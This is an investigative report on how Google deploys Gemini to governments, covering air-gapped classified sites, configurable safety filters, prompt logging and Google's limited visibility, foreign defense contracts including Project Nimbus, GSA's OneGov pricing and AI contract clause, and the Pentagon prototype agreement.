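The delay since then is hard to measure. In April 2026 Sambi announced the "latest Gemini Flash models" for connected customers and said air-gapped customers already had support for them, but gave no version number. The IL6 list, which Google Cloud last reviewed two days before Sambi's announcement, includes only the names Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Gemini Flash-8B. Only Flash-8B gives a clue to the models' age, because Google used that name for a small model in the Gemini 1.5 generation, which dates from 2024. The list shows that the government has authorized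 Flash-8B, but not whether anyone still uses it.

Google Cloud's technical documentation page *Available Generative AI models*, written for users of the air-gapped version, is no more helpful. It covers only two models, and neither is Gemini. Both produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can find similar texts.

Google could also be running an old model at a disconnected site after dropping it elsewhere. Google Cloud lists October 20, 2026 as the end of support for Gemini 2.5 Flash on its cloud platform. A site that installed the model in August 2025 and never replaced it would by now be running a model that ordinary cloud customers had to stop using, while the public has moved on to Gemini 4. No public version number shows whether any site still runs the old model or whether Gemini 4 has reached an air-gapped system.

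The same model may be able to do less in a disconnected installation. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* listed a limit of 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments) for the air-gapped version, or roughly 24,000 English words. The public Gemini 2.5 models accept about a million tokens. Seven months later, Driggers promised "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, and mentioned that administrators can adjust how much text each user may submit. He was talking about a different product, so both accounts could be right.

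Because of these differences, Google's published safety tests of its newest public model don't apply to an older model at a classified site. The older model is usually less capable, which reduces some dangers, but its safety training is also older.

### Filters and who can change them

In Google's ordinary cloud, two kinds of filter check Gemini's answers for harmful content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes fixed filters, which block child sexual abuse material and personal information, and configurable filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The customer sets the thresholds for the configurable filters, which are off by default. A prompt that gets the model to produce harmful content doesn't automatically get that content past the filters, but they check only answers, not prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Safety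 (Responsible AI)*.

Google is much vaguer about the filters in disconnected installations. When it released Gemini on GDC, it advertised AI-driven safety tools that automatically remove harmful content and enforce the rules of the customer's industry. The IL6 list has no separate entry for such a tool or for Model Armor, the filter that some civilian agencies can use in Google's accredited cloud. The Gemini software may still include filters. These pages don't show which filters a Secret site has, or whether they include the fixed filters of the public cloud.

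Under Google's terms, a customer that disables or modifies a safety filter, or has Google do it, is solely responsible for the output. The clause applies only where the service permits such changes, and it doesn't list which filters are adjustable. Some changes would be reasonable. An analyst who studies terrorist propaganda needs a model that can quote it, and a filter for dangerous content might block much of a bomb disposal manual. The weakness is that the terms don't require anyone to tell Google's safety staff which filters a customer has switched off, or why.

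Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, could change its behavior more deeply than any filter setting. Under the same terms, customers may be able to fine-tune a Google model on their own data. The customer has sole access to the resulting model, and Google may not use or inspect it without permission. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse requests, even when nobody intends it. Google's ordinary cloud offers tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it is unclear from the public documentation whether customers can tune Gemini in the air-gapped version.

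The terms also include Google's Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI, which the customer must follow. One clause lets Google suspend generative services immediately on suspicion alone, but it covers only two offenses: using the output to copy or replace Google's models, and offering the service to people under 18. Separate clauses let Google suspend customers who reverse engineer its products or fail to protect its models. The fastest remedies in these terms mostly protect Google's intellectual property, though the main agreement may give it a wider right to suspend customers.

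### One prompt, from the keyboard to the answer

Suppose an analyst at an air-gapped Secret site wants a summary of 40 aircraft maintenance reports. Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* describes in detail the route a request takes in the connected version. The route inside an air-gapped building is probably similar, since the prompt stays on the local network in both cases, but the steps here combine documentation for the two versions and are partly inferred.

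1. **Signing in.** The analyst logs in through the agency's own identity system. It records who logged in and when, and the agency's administrators can read that record.

2. **The application.** The analyst types the request into a program that the agency or a contractor built. The program adds standing instructions for the model and attaches the reports. If they are too long for Gemini, a search tool may first pick out the relevant passages. The program can save the whole conversation, in which case its administrators and the agency's auditors can read every word.

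3. **The access token.** The program sends Gemini a token, a temporary digital pass. In the connected version, a token lasts 12 hours and belongs to a service account, meaning an account for a program instead of a person. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list individual user identity as unsupported. The platform's audit log might therefore show that the maintenance program made a request without showing which analyst was behind it.

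4. **The local network.** The request travels to the server that runs Gemini. Network logs record which machines communicated and when, and a detection system looks for signs of an intrusion. The site's security staff can read these records, which would normally not include the text of the prompt.

5. **The gateway.** At sites that have the AI gateway Sambi announced in April 2026, this software chooses a model and a chip for the request. It logs every call to a model. Sambi didn't specify whether the log holds the prompt and answer or only details such as the time and the model's name.

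6. **The model and its filters.** Gemini reads the prompt and generates an answer, which a filter may block. On Cirrascale's server, the text of a session disappears when the session ends unless the customer chooses to keep it, according to Driggers. Google Cloud doesn't state for the air-gapped version whether a blocked answer leaves a record of its own.

7. **The answer.** The text returns to the program, which displays it and may save it. The system also calculates the bill on site.

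The site's logging system collects many of these records in one place. According to Google Cloud's data sheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, customers can search the logs, decide how long to keep them, and send them to their own security software. Customers can also manage their own encryption keys.

Operators from Google or a partner might work on the machines that hold a customer's data, but that doesn't entitle them to read it. Under the support rules in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped*, the customer controls all access to its data, and the terms treat the model's answers as customer data. An agency that asks Google for technical help must leave such data out of the request, so a technician may learn that Gemini crashed without learning what anyone had asked it.

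Very little of this reaches Google by other routes. In the connected version, Google's cloud receives technical measurements of the system, while prompts stay on the premises. Google's console doesn't show even how much an air-gapped system is used. Dell advertises a flat license per server with no tracking, so Google has no commercial reason to count requests for that product.

Suppose the analyst had instead spent a week asking Gemini how to make a nerve agent, rewording the question 300 times. If the agency kept full logs, it would have the exact wording of each attempt and perhaps the analyst's name. Google would not know unless the agency told it. Google's published terms require customers to promptly report unauthorized use of its "Software", but they classify the generative models on its AI platform as a "Service", so that duty doesn't clearly cover misuse of Gemini. Customers must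 also report a breach that exposes the models to people without permission to handle them, but an authorized employee who only types prompts hasn't caused such a breach.

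## Governments outside the United States, 2021 to 2026

When Google released Gemini for air-gapped data centers in August 2025, the only government customers it named were three agencies in Singapore. Germany, Britain, NATO and Australia have signed contracts for the same platform, but the announcements don't mention Gemini.

### Singapore

The work of the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), part of Singapore's Ministry of Defence, includes cyber defense. In November 2023, CSIT (2023) announced a pilot of GDC Hosted, the earlier name of GDC air-gapped. It had already given Google its technical requirements to help improve the product. The pilot used Google's older machine learning tools, not Gemini.

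The other two agencies are GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for the police and border control. According to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*, all three would be among the first in the world to use Gemini on the air-gapped platform. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, said this would let the agency process data for "highly sensitive systems" in a data center under its own control. It is unclear what the agencies have since done with Gemini or what they paid for it.

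Goh was more cautious about AI agents. GovTech planned to buy a few licenses for Agentspace, Google's agent platform, and try the platform in a separate test environment before using it more widely. Google was to help develop that environment, so it may learn more from the experiment than from the agencies' work on disconnected machines.

It is also unclear who runs Gemini in Singapore. CSIT said in 2023 that customers install updates and new models themselves, and that it would keep "total operational control" of its data and software. Computer Weekly describes the 2025 product as "fully managed", and Google's standard terms require Google to operate the installation for at least some generative models. CSIT may have given up some control to get Gemini, or negotiated its own terms.

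### Contracts that don't mention Gemini

In 2025 BWI, the German armed forces' federally owned IT provider, signed a framework agreement with Google's German public-sector subsidiary, as heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* reported. BWI will set up two physically separate air-gapped clouds in the military's own data centers by the end of 2027, so that one can take over if the other fails. According to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*, a key reason for choosing Google was that SAP's business software, which the armed forces use for logistics and administration, needs a particular kind of platform. The project would therefore make sense even without generative AI.

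Google discussed the German system in *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a lobbying letter in the German parliament's public register. Google wrote that the air-gapped product has no connection to an outside network and can in principle run without updates. Running without updates may be acceptable for logistics software, but it would leave a language model open to new jailbreaks. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Google's standard terms, which set a 30-day deadline for updates for customers who run their own installation.

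On September 12, 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to build an air-gapped cloud for the UK Ministry of Defence. Defense intelligence and national security specialists will use it, partly to share classified information with the United States, according to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*. Google is hiring a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology, so its employees will probably work more closely with the British system than with the German one. Neither government has published rules on what Google's employees may see.

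Google said the British platform would make it possible to add its "advanced AI and machine learning tools". Gemini had been generally available on GDC air-gapped for about two weeks by then, so the ministry could have ordered it, but neither Google nor the ministry said it had. Britain's Department for Transport uses Gemini for a much less sensitive job, analyzing responses to public consultations. Shirodkar writes that this should save £4 million a year.

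On November 24, Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract with the NATO Communications and Information Agency to supply air-gapped GDC. The system is for classified work at a NATO center that runs joint training and analysis with Ukraine. Installation was due in the following months.

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced its own agreement on December 19, a multi-year "deed of standing offer" for air-gapped cloud services. A standing offer sets the terms for later orders, so the signing doesn't show what the department has bought. The department declined to comment further and said all specific details would stay confidential.

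| Buyer | Announced | Published value | Air-gapped? | Gemini? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: CSIT, GovTech and HTX | 2023 (CSIT's pilot), 2025 (Gemini) | None | Yes | Confirmed |
| German armed forces, through BWI | 2025 | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| UK Ministry of Defence | September 2025 | £400 million | Yes | Not mentioned |
| NATO Communications and Information Agency | November 2025 | "Multi-million-dollar" | Yes | Not mentioned |
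| Australian Department of Defence | December 2025 | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Israel (Project Nimbus) | 2021 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | No | Contract predates Gemini |

Any of the buyers with air-gapped GDC could add Gemini later without telling the public.

### What "sovereign" cloud promises

Google sells all of these air-gapped systems as "sovereign" cloud, a term with no settled meaning. *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), a comment from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that disagreement about the term among NATO members delays purchases. Google's version has four main parts: local data, local operators, control of encryption keys, and continued service if Google or the US government withdraws.

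Keeping data in the country is the simplest promise, but with AI it depends on where the model runs as well as where the files are stored. A prompt stored in London could still be sent abroad for processing. *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, by Google Cloud executives Gupta and Haridas, lists ten countries, including Britain, Germany and Singapore, where Google promises local processing for some Gemini models.

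A local company can also run the system in place of Google. Google Cloud (2025) lists such partners in Spain, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Japan, among other countries. In France the operator is S3NS, which works with the French defense and technology group Thales. w.media's *Google Cloud partners with Thales to launch sovereign cloud in Germany* (2026) reports that Google and Thales announced a similar service for Germany in May 2026, to be run by a new German company. These services use Google Cloud Dedicated, which is separate from Google's ordinary cloud but normally still connected to Google. The partner can monitor the system, reverse Google's changes and, in exceptional circumstances, block software updates. If Gemini runs on such a system, the partner could presumably block a safety update too.

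With external key management, the customer or a partner keeps the encryption keys outside Google's cloud, and Google has to give a reason each time it asks to use one. This can stop Google from opening saved conversations later, including to investigate misuse. It doesn't hide prompts from the model, which needs readable text to produce an answer. Thales should hold the keys for the German service by the end of 2026, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

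The promise of continued service is meant to address the fear that Washington could order an American company to cut off a foreign customer. Techzine cites a case in which Microsoft blocked the email account of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Gupta and Haridas promise that Google will use "all available legal avenues" to limit, change or object to any government order to suspend its cloud services. They don't promise that Google would disobey the order if it lost in court.

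The technical guarantees are stronger. Google designed Dedicated to run for up to 12 months after losing its connection, according to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, and an air-gapped system has no such time limit. Google also says it will let qualified local companies use its code to provide its cloud services in their own countries. Gupta and Haridas don't say whether this offer includes Gemini's weights, so a replacement operator might keep the cloud running but have only an old model, or none.

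These guarantees protect a customer regardless of why Google wants to stop serving it. The German armed forces could keep working if a US president ordered Google to leave, but also if Google found that they were misusing Gemini.

### Project Nimbus

Israel sought similar protection through a contract. In 2021 it hired Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI to its government, including the military, for an initial seven years. The contract, called Project Nimbus, is worth $1.2 billion in total. The companies built data centers in Israel for it, but these are part of their ordinary cloud businesses, so Google could in principle cut off a user.

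Google knew about the risks before it signed the Project Nimbus contract with Israel. Four months before the deal became public, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that Israel could use its services for human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald. An internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) found that Google would be unable to fully monitor or prevent harmful uses, and that the contract could oblige Google to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations into Israel's use of the technology.

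The Intercept (2024) reported, from contract documents and a company email, that Google's general terms of service don't govern Nimbus. It reported that Google and Israel had written "adjusted" terms instead, but the reporters couldn't establish how these differed from the general terms.

In late 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published a more detailed account, which The Wire republished. Their sources were leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and people familiar with the negotiations. They reported that, under the contract, Google and Amazon cannot restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. A Finance Ministry analysis concluded that Israel could use any service as it wished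 unless it broke Israeli law, infringed copyright or resold the technology.

The reporters also described a secret warning system. If a foreign court made Google hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, Google would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). Israeli officials recognized that their demands might conflict with US law.

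Google declined to tell the reporters which demands it had accepted. It called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong" and said it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus. That reply doesn't establish whether Google's standard terms apply, because the "adjusted" terms are also terms of service. The leaked documents are fairly strong evidence, since they include the final contract and the ministry's analysis of it, but Google and Israel have not released the full text.

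Google had earlier said that Nimbus was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to KQED. The statement describes the contract's purpose and doesn't forbid anything. Several Israeli security sources told the +972 reporters that the army had used the data centers and other infrastructure extensively.

Google signed Nimbus while its 2018 AI Principles still excluded surveillance that violates international norms. That exclusion could stop Google from building a surveillance tool for Israel. But if the reported terms are accurate, Google had given up much of its power to stop Israel from using general-purpose services for such surveillance. Nothing in the reporting on Nimbus suggests that Google could turn down individual jobs the way Kurian expected it to under the Pentagon's JWCC contract.

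Microsoft had more freedom under its separate contracts with Israel. In September 2025 it withdrew some products from the Israeli military after the same three news organizations revealed that Israel had stored a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could act because the reporting alerted it to the misuse and it had both the right and the technical means to withdraw the products. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google doesn't have that right, though it has the technical means. At an air-gapped site, Google may be allowed to act but has no technical way to do so, and it is less likely to learn of misuse.

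### How these deployments differ from American ones

When Gemini runs in a foreign government's data center, its weights come under that country's jurisdiction. If Google wanted to remove the model and the government refused, Google might have to go to that country's courts, where the government could argue that national security required it to keep the system running. No government is known to have done this. A foreign government could also try to copy the weights, which makes protections against theft more important.

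American law still applies to some of these systems. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. This matters for a service like Nimbus, but much less for an air-gapped site, where Google may have no access to the data. US export rules may also apply, because Gemini is American technology and runs on advanced Nvidia chips. Google's announcements of the British and NATO contracts don't mention an export license, so it is unclear whether those deals needed one or what conditions it might include.

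The terms Google negotiates with US agencies don't apply to foreign buyers. Each government has its own contract, and none of the rules on use for the air-gapped deals have been published. The most specific public statement is about Britain, where Google says it is supporting the project in line with JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's ethics rules. The ministry can change those rules without Google's consent. Google hasn't said whether the British contract also includes its own Prohibited Use Policy, as its standard terms do, and the reporting on Nimbus is a good reason not to assume that it does.

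## Gemini for Government and the civilian agencies, from August 2025

On August 21, 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, announced that any federal agency could have Gemini for Government for $0.47. That price covered the whole agency, not each employee.

### What 47 cents bought

The agreement is part of OneGov, a program that GSA announced in spring 2025 to centralize how agencies buy software. Agencies had usually bought commercial software from resellers that each negotiated with them separately. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued that this led to duplicate purchases, inconsistent terms and weaker bargaining power, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with the manufacturer, though agencies still order Gemini through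 a reseller.

GSA said the package included search across an agency's own information, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, ready-made AI agents, and tools for employees to build their own agents. Karen Dahut, chief executive of Google Public Sector, added that agencies could pair the package with Google's development platform to tune models (Dahut, 2025, *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’*). The standard setup has 1,000 users, and an agency could add more at no cost during the promotion, according to a flyer from the reseller Carahsoft (*Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal*).

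OpenAI and Anthropic had already made $1 offers. PYMNTS's *Google Offers Gemini to Government Workers for 47 Cents* noted that OpenAI's offer covered the executive branch and Anthropic's covered all three branches, while Google offered a wider platform of cloud services, models and agents. Reporters described Anthropic's price both as $1 per agency and as $1 per user. Even at $1 per user, an agency with 50,000 employees would have paid $50,000, so price gave agencies little reason to choose one supplier over another.

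### When the offer ends

GSA announced the offer as "valid through 2026", Dahut priced it "for a year", and Carahsoft gave September 30, 2026 as the last day. September 30 was probably the deadline for ordering, and the year was probably the term of each order, since Carahsoft advertised a price of $0.47 for one year and an offer "available through" September 30. The government's fiscal year 2026 also ended on September 30, so GSA may have meant the fiscal year when it said "2026". But Carahsoft's flyer also describes the promotional price as valid only until September 30, so an agency that ordered late couldn't be sure of a full year at that price.

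Google then extended the offer twice. The first extension ran out on November 15, 2026. Two days later, GSA updated its website with a new end date of February 28, 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). The deal also takes 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services.

Google's two main rivals have stopped charging a nominal price. The table shows the terms on GSA's *Buy SI* page as of November 25, 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

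| Supplier | Price | Until | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |

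Google hasn't announced what it will charge from March 2027. Carahsoft's flyer says only that customers must renew at a price per user. That would be easier to budget for than a price per token. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner considers per-token prices hard to predict. But an agency that gave everyone a free account might have to pay for many that nobody uses.

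### What is cleared at each level

The $0.47 price covers the whole package, but not all offices are allowed to use every feature. Google Cloud's deployment guidance lists each feature's status separately for FedRAMP High, which applies to civilian agencies, and IL4, which applies to the Pentagon.

| Feature | FedRAMP High | IL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search of approved data stores, document uploads, choice of model | Authorized | Authorized |
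| Deep Research agent, agent gallery, tool for building agents | Authorized | Under review |
| Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), except its audio and video summaries and some other features | Authorized | Under review |
| Image generation with Nano Banana | Authorized | Under review |
| Live connections to Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce | Authorized | Under review |
| Video generation with Veo | Turn off | Turn off |

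An IL4 office therefore gets a chatbot that can search its files, but few of the agents that Google advertised. Civilian offices get nearly everything, and the main exception is Veo. Google's chief executive named Veo as part of the package in GSA's announcement, but thirteen months later Google was telling agencies at both levels to switch it off.

Google gives less detail for IL5. Live connections to outside systems are still not authorized at that level, but some connectors that copy data into Gemini's own index can meet the requirements.

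Gemini 4 Argon is on Google's list of built-in models, which covers FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5, and the rules for arms-export and criminal justice data. Google records each model's status separately for each standard, so a listed model isn't necessarily cleared for all of them, and an IL5 administrator has to check Argon's entry. Still, the list shows that Google is bringing its newest models to the accredited cloud quickly.

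Agencies can also use more than 200 models from Google's catalog, including other companies' models. If an agency deploys a third-party model itself, Google maintains the authorization for the servers, but the agency is responsible for making the model comply with the security rules. Google's safety tests of Gemini don't measure how such a model behaves.

### Who configures the system

Google runs the servers and provides Assured Workloads, a set of controls that applies the rules of a chosen security standard to everything in a folder. For example, the controls make an agency keep its Gemini app in the United States. The agency creates the folder, sets up the network, decides who may log in and connects its data.

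The agency also has to find and turn off features that the product's FedRAMP High authorization doesn't cover, because Assured Workloads doesn't block them all. These include the model's memory of earlier conversations, answers based on Google Search or Google Maps, and the collection of data on how people use the app. A few unauthorized features can't be turned off, so Google advises agencies to train employees not to use them.

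Google's instructions also conflict on the Model Armor filter. Google Cloud describes the filter as required in a separate document on securing Gemini for FedRAMP High and IL5, but its deployment guidance has IL4 customers turn it off.

### Who can see the prompts

The agency can see the most if it sets up the logs. Google Cloud advises agencies to keep records of administrators' actions and data access in storage that nobody can alter and that the agency's security staff can search. It also recommends alerts for surges in requests and for AI service accounts that appear to be in two distant places at once.

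Such alerts are better at detecting a stolen account than an employee who misuses a legitimate one. A laboratory worker who asks one careful question a day about growing a dangerous pathogen causes no surge. Model Armor might block some of the questions, and the agency might find the rest if it saves the text of prompts and someone reads it. Google Cloud's security document doesn't specify whether the recommended logs include that text.

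Google can monitor use here much more easily than at an air-gapped site, since every prompt passes through its own machines. But its deployment guidance doesn't mention abuse monitoring, which leaves it unclear whether Google scans agencies' prompts by default, whether it keeps suspicious ones, who at Google may read them, or whether an agency can opt out.

Under the guidance, agencies may cache data in memory, keeping it temporarily so that the system can respond faster. Google Cloud instructs them to turn off "durable" caching and refers them to a page on "zero data retention". If Google keeps no copies of prompts, it could still block them automatically, but its staff couldn't review them later to investigate a pattern of misuse.

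The launch announcements by GSA and Dahut don't list any forbidden uses. Even if Google's Prohibited Use Policy applies in the government cloud, a federal contract can override a supplier's commercial terms, and in 2026 GSA proposed to do that.

### GSA's contract clause

In March 2026, GSA released a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would give the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would prevail over the supplier's own terms. The law firm Baker Botts summarized the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

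GSA specified that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights under the draft, so Gemini could have kept the refusals it learned in safety training. But Google might have had to remove a filter that enforced only its own policy. The license would still have excluded requests for help with an illegal weapon, but it would have allowed a request to rank surveillance targets if the surveillance was lawful, even if Google's AI Principles implied otherwise.

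GSA also wanted suppliers to handle government data "eyes off". Their employees could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each time they did. Automated scanning isn't human review, so Google might still have been able to scan for abuse. It is less clear whether an employee could then read a suspicious prompt. Federal law counts violations of acceptable use policies as security incidents, which would support allowing it, but the draft gave Google's own policies little force against lawful government use.

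GSA proposed replacing the supplier's control with more government oversight. Agencies could test the system at any time with their own benchmarks, including for safety, and suppliers would have seven days to report a change that weakened its safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that an unelected company shouldn't be able to veto lawful public work. But the agency that wants to use the model would often judge for itself whether the use is lawful, and Google's staff would have little chance to notice a mistake. The draft did let an agency and its contractor agree on different license and data terms for a particular order.

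After objections from industry, GSA (2026) published a much narrower draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of each contract or order, and only features that were commercially available. GSA also said that contractors would not have to disclose model weights. Crowell & Moring doesn't mention what happened to the ban on refusals based on a supplier's policies.

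The June draft would have given Google somewhat more control, because an agency that bought Gemini to answer letters from the public could not automatically use it for surveillance. In practice, that control would depend largely on how the agency described the work.

GSA also divided responsibility among the companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it and deliver it to the government. Google would probably fill at least three of these roles for Gemini. The contractor that signs with GSA may be a reseller such as Carahsoft, which would have to pass the relevant duties on to Google.

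GSA issued a final version around October 1 as a "deviation", a change it can use before it completes formal rulemaking. The final version took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA had adopted some of the public's suggestions, and Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The two drafts differ so much that readers can't rely on either for the final wording.

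It is also unclear whether the clause binds Google yet. GSA issued it for new contracts, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Google's agreement dates from 2025, but its latest extension came a month after the clause took effect. GSA could have added the clause then, though the price list doesn't mention it. Google declined to comment on the extension.

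### How much agencies use it

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools under OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products. Her figures cover all suppliers, and many of the people with access may never have logged in. OpenAI says it has more than a million users in federal, state and local government. When FedScoop asked Google about Gemini, the company sent only links to examples.

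The Department of Health and Human Services, one named user, already has "Gemini for government services", a newer product that Google released in preview in October 2026 for tasks such as interpreting policy, checking purchases and processing documents. *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) quotes Dahut as saying at the launch that Gemini had "powered flight readiness and astronaut safety" for NASA's Artemis II mission. The claim comes from the person in charge of selling the product and could mean anything from summarizing manuals to checking safety data.

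Dahut also said that Gemini would help more than 100 million people find public services through America.gov, a new government website. If the public can type requests there, the risk of misuse will be closer to an ordinary chatbot's than to an office tool's, because an agency can't vet or discipline the users.

GSA credits its AI offers with $1.4 billion of OneGov's nearly $1.7 billion in savings, as Will reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). If GSA calculated this by comparing the promotional prices with list prices, the total includes licenses that agencies would never have bought at full price, so it measures the size of the discount rather than the reduction in government spending.

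### The risk of dependence

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the main costs will come after a promotion ends. By then, employees have built their routines around the tool, and replacing it means disrupting their work as well as paying for another license. She pointed out that federal purchasing rules already contain a warning about suppliers that set a price below cost to win a customer. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged agencies to secure future terms before they rely on a product.

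Removing the tools could also make AI use harder to monitor. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization hadn't approved. If an agency dropped Gemini, some employees might move their work to personal accounts, where the agency has no logs.

GSA's officials accept that prices will rise. Smeltzer said so in August, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), but added that some agencies had used the offers as a starting point for negotiating their own contracts. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had expected suppliers to base renewal prices on actual use and explain their costs. GSA advises agencies to start with a small group of users and set consumption limits.

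The first renewals support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for use, which is consistent with Tillipman's argument, but GSA obtained large discounts that last for more than two years. GSA (2026) called OpenAI's terms "stable, discounted pricing". The discount percentage is stable, but an agency's bill will also depend on OpenAI's list prices and how many tokens its employees use. Google's customers have had less certainty, with two short extensions and no published price for March 2027.

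An agency using Gemini for Government can switch from Gemini to Claude without leaving Google's platform, which reduces its dependence on Google's models. Leaving the platform would be harder. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to let agencies export conversations and documents in open formats, but an agency would still have to rebuild its agents and data connections elsewhere and retrain its staff.

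## The Pentagon's prototype contract and GenAI.mil, from July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google Public Sector an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes of advanced AI. The prototypes were for "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to the Pentagon's list of that day's awards, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of War, 2025). "Enterprise" here means business such as office work, purchasing and logistics.

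The $200 million is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may spend much less. It committed $1,999,998 at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. The deal started smaller than the Maven contract, which Google executives had put at $9 million, but could grow far larger.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), which made the awards, wanted the companies to develop AI agents for various military tasks. The office also said, without naming the models, that the Pentagon was already offering generative AI inside the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2019.

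Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), was mostly about infrastructure. Kelly wrote that the Pentagon could use Google's AI chips, its Agentspace platform and its data centers across the continental United States.

The agreement's length is unclear. The Pentagon estimated that the work would end in July 2026, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, an entry in a database of government contracts, lists a two-year duration. Neither record shows how much of the $200 million the Pentagon has spent.

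### A contract outside the usual rules

The Pentagon used an "other transaction" agreement, which US law defines mainly as one that isn't an ordinary procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, doesn't apply to it. Neither do many of the laws on how suppliers account for their costs and who owns the resulting inventions. The two sides negotiate such terms themselves, which makes these agreements attractive to technology companies that don't want to reorganize their business around government rules.

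In this part of the law, "prototype" includes a new military use for a product already on sale, so Google didn't have to invent anything to qualify. The Pentagon can buy the finished product without another competition if it chose the supplier through a competition and the prototype succeeds. HigherGov lists Google's agreement as competed, so a successful $2 million prototype could lead directly to a large order.

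Outsiders can't look up standard clauses to learn what this agreement contains. Much of an ordinary federal contract comes from published regulations, so a reader can often work out its terms without seeing it. An other transaction agreement limits how the military uses Gemini, or lets Google inspect that use, only if the negotiators wrote that in. GSA's new AI clause probably doesn't apply here either, since GSA wrote it for its own contracts.

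### What Google agreed to do

Some of the contract text became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' agreements and later amendments. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the records.

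The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their intended uses included combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. That is much broader than the office work Google emphasizes when it talks about Gemini at the Pentagon.

Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon. It gives feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and briefs officials on how Google's models perform and how it expects the technology to develop. In classified and unclassified meetings, it tells them how US adversaries use AI. Google leads seminars on "responsible AI", and its engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, in which people play through a simulated situation.

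The Pentagon may also give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for future AI use. It hoped this exchange would help them refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

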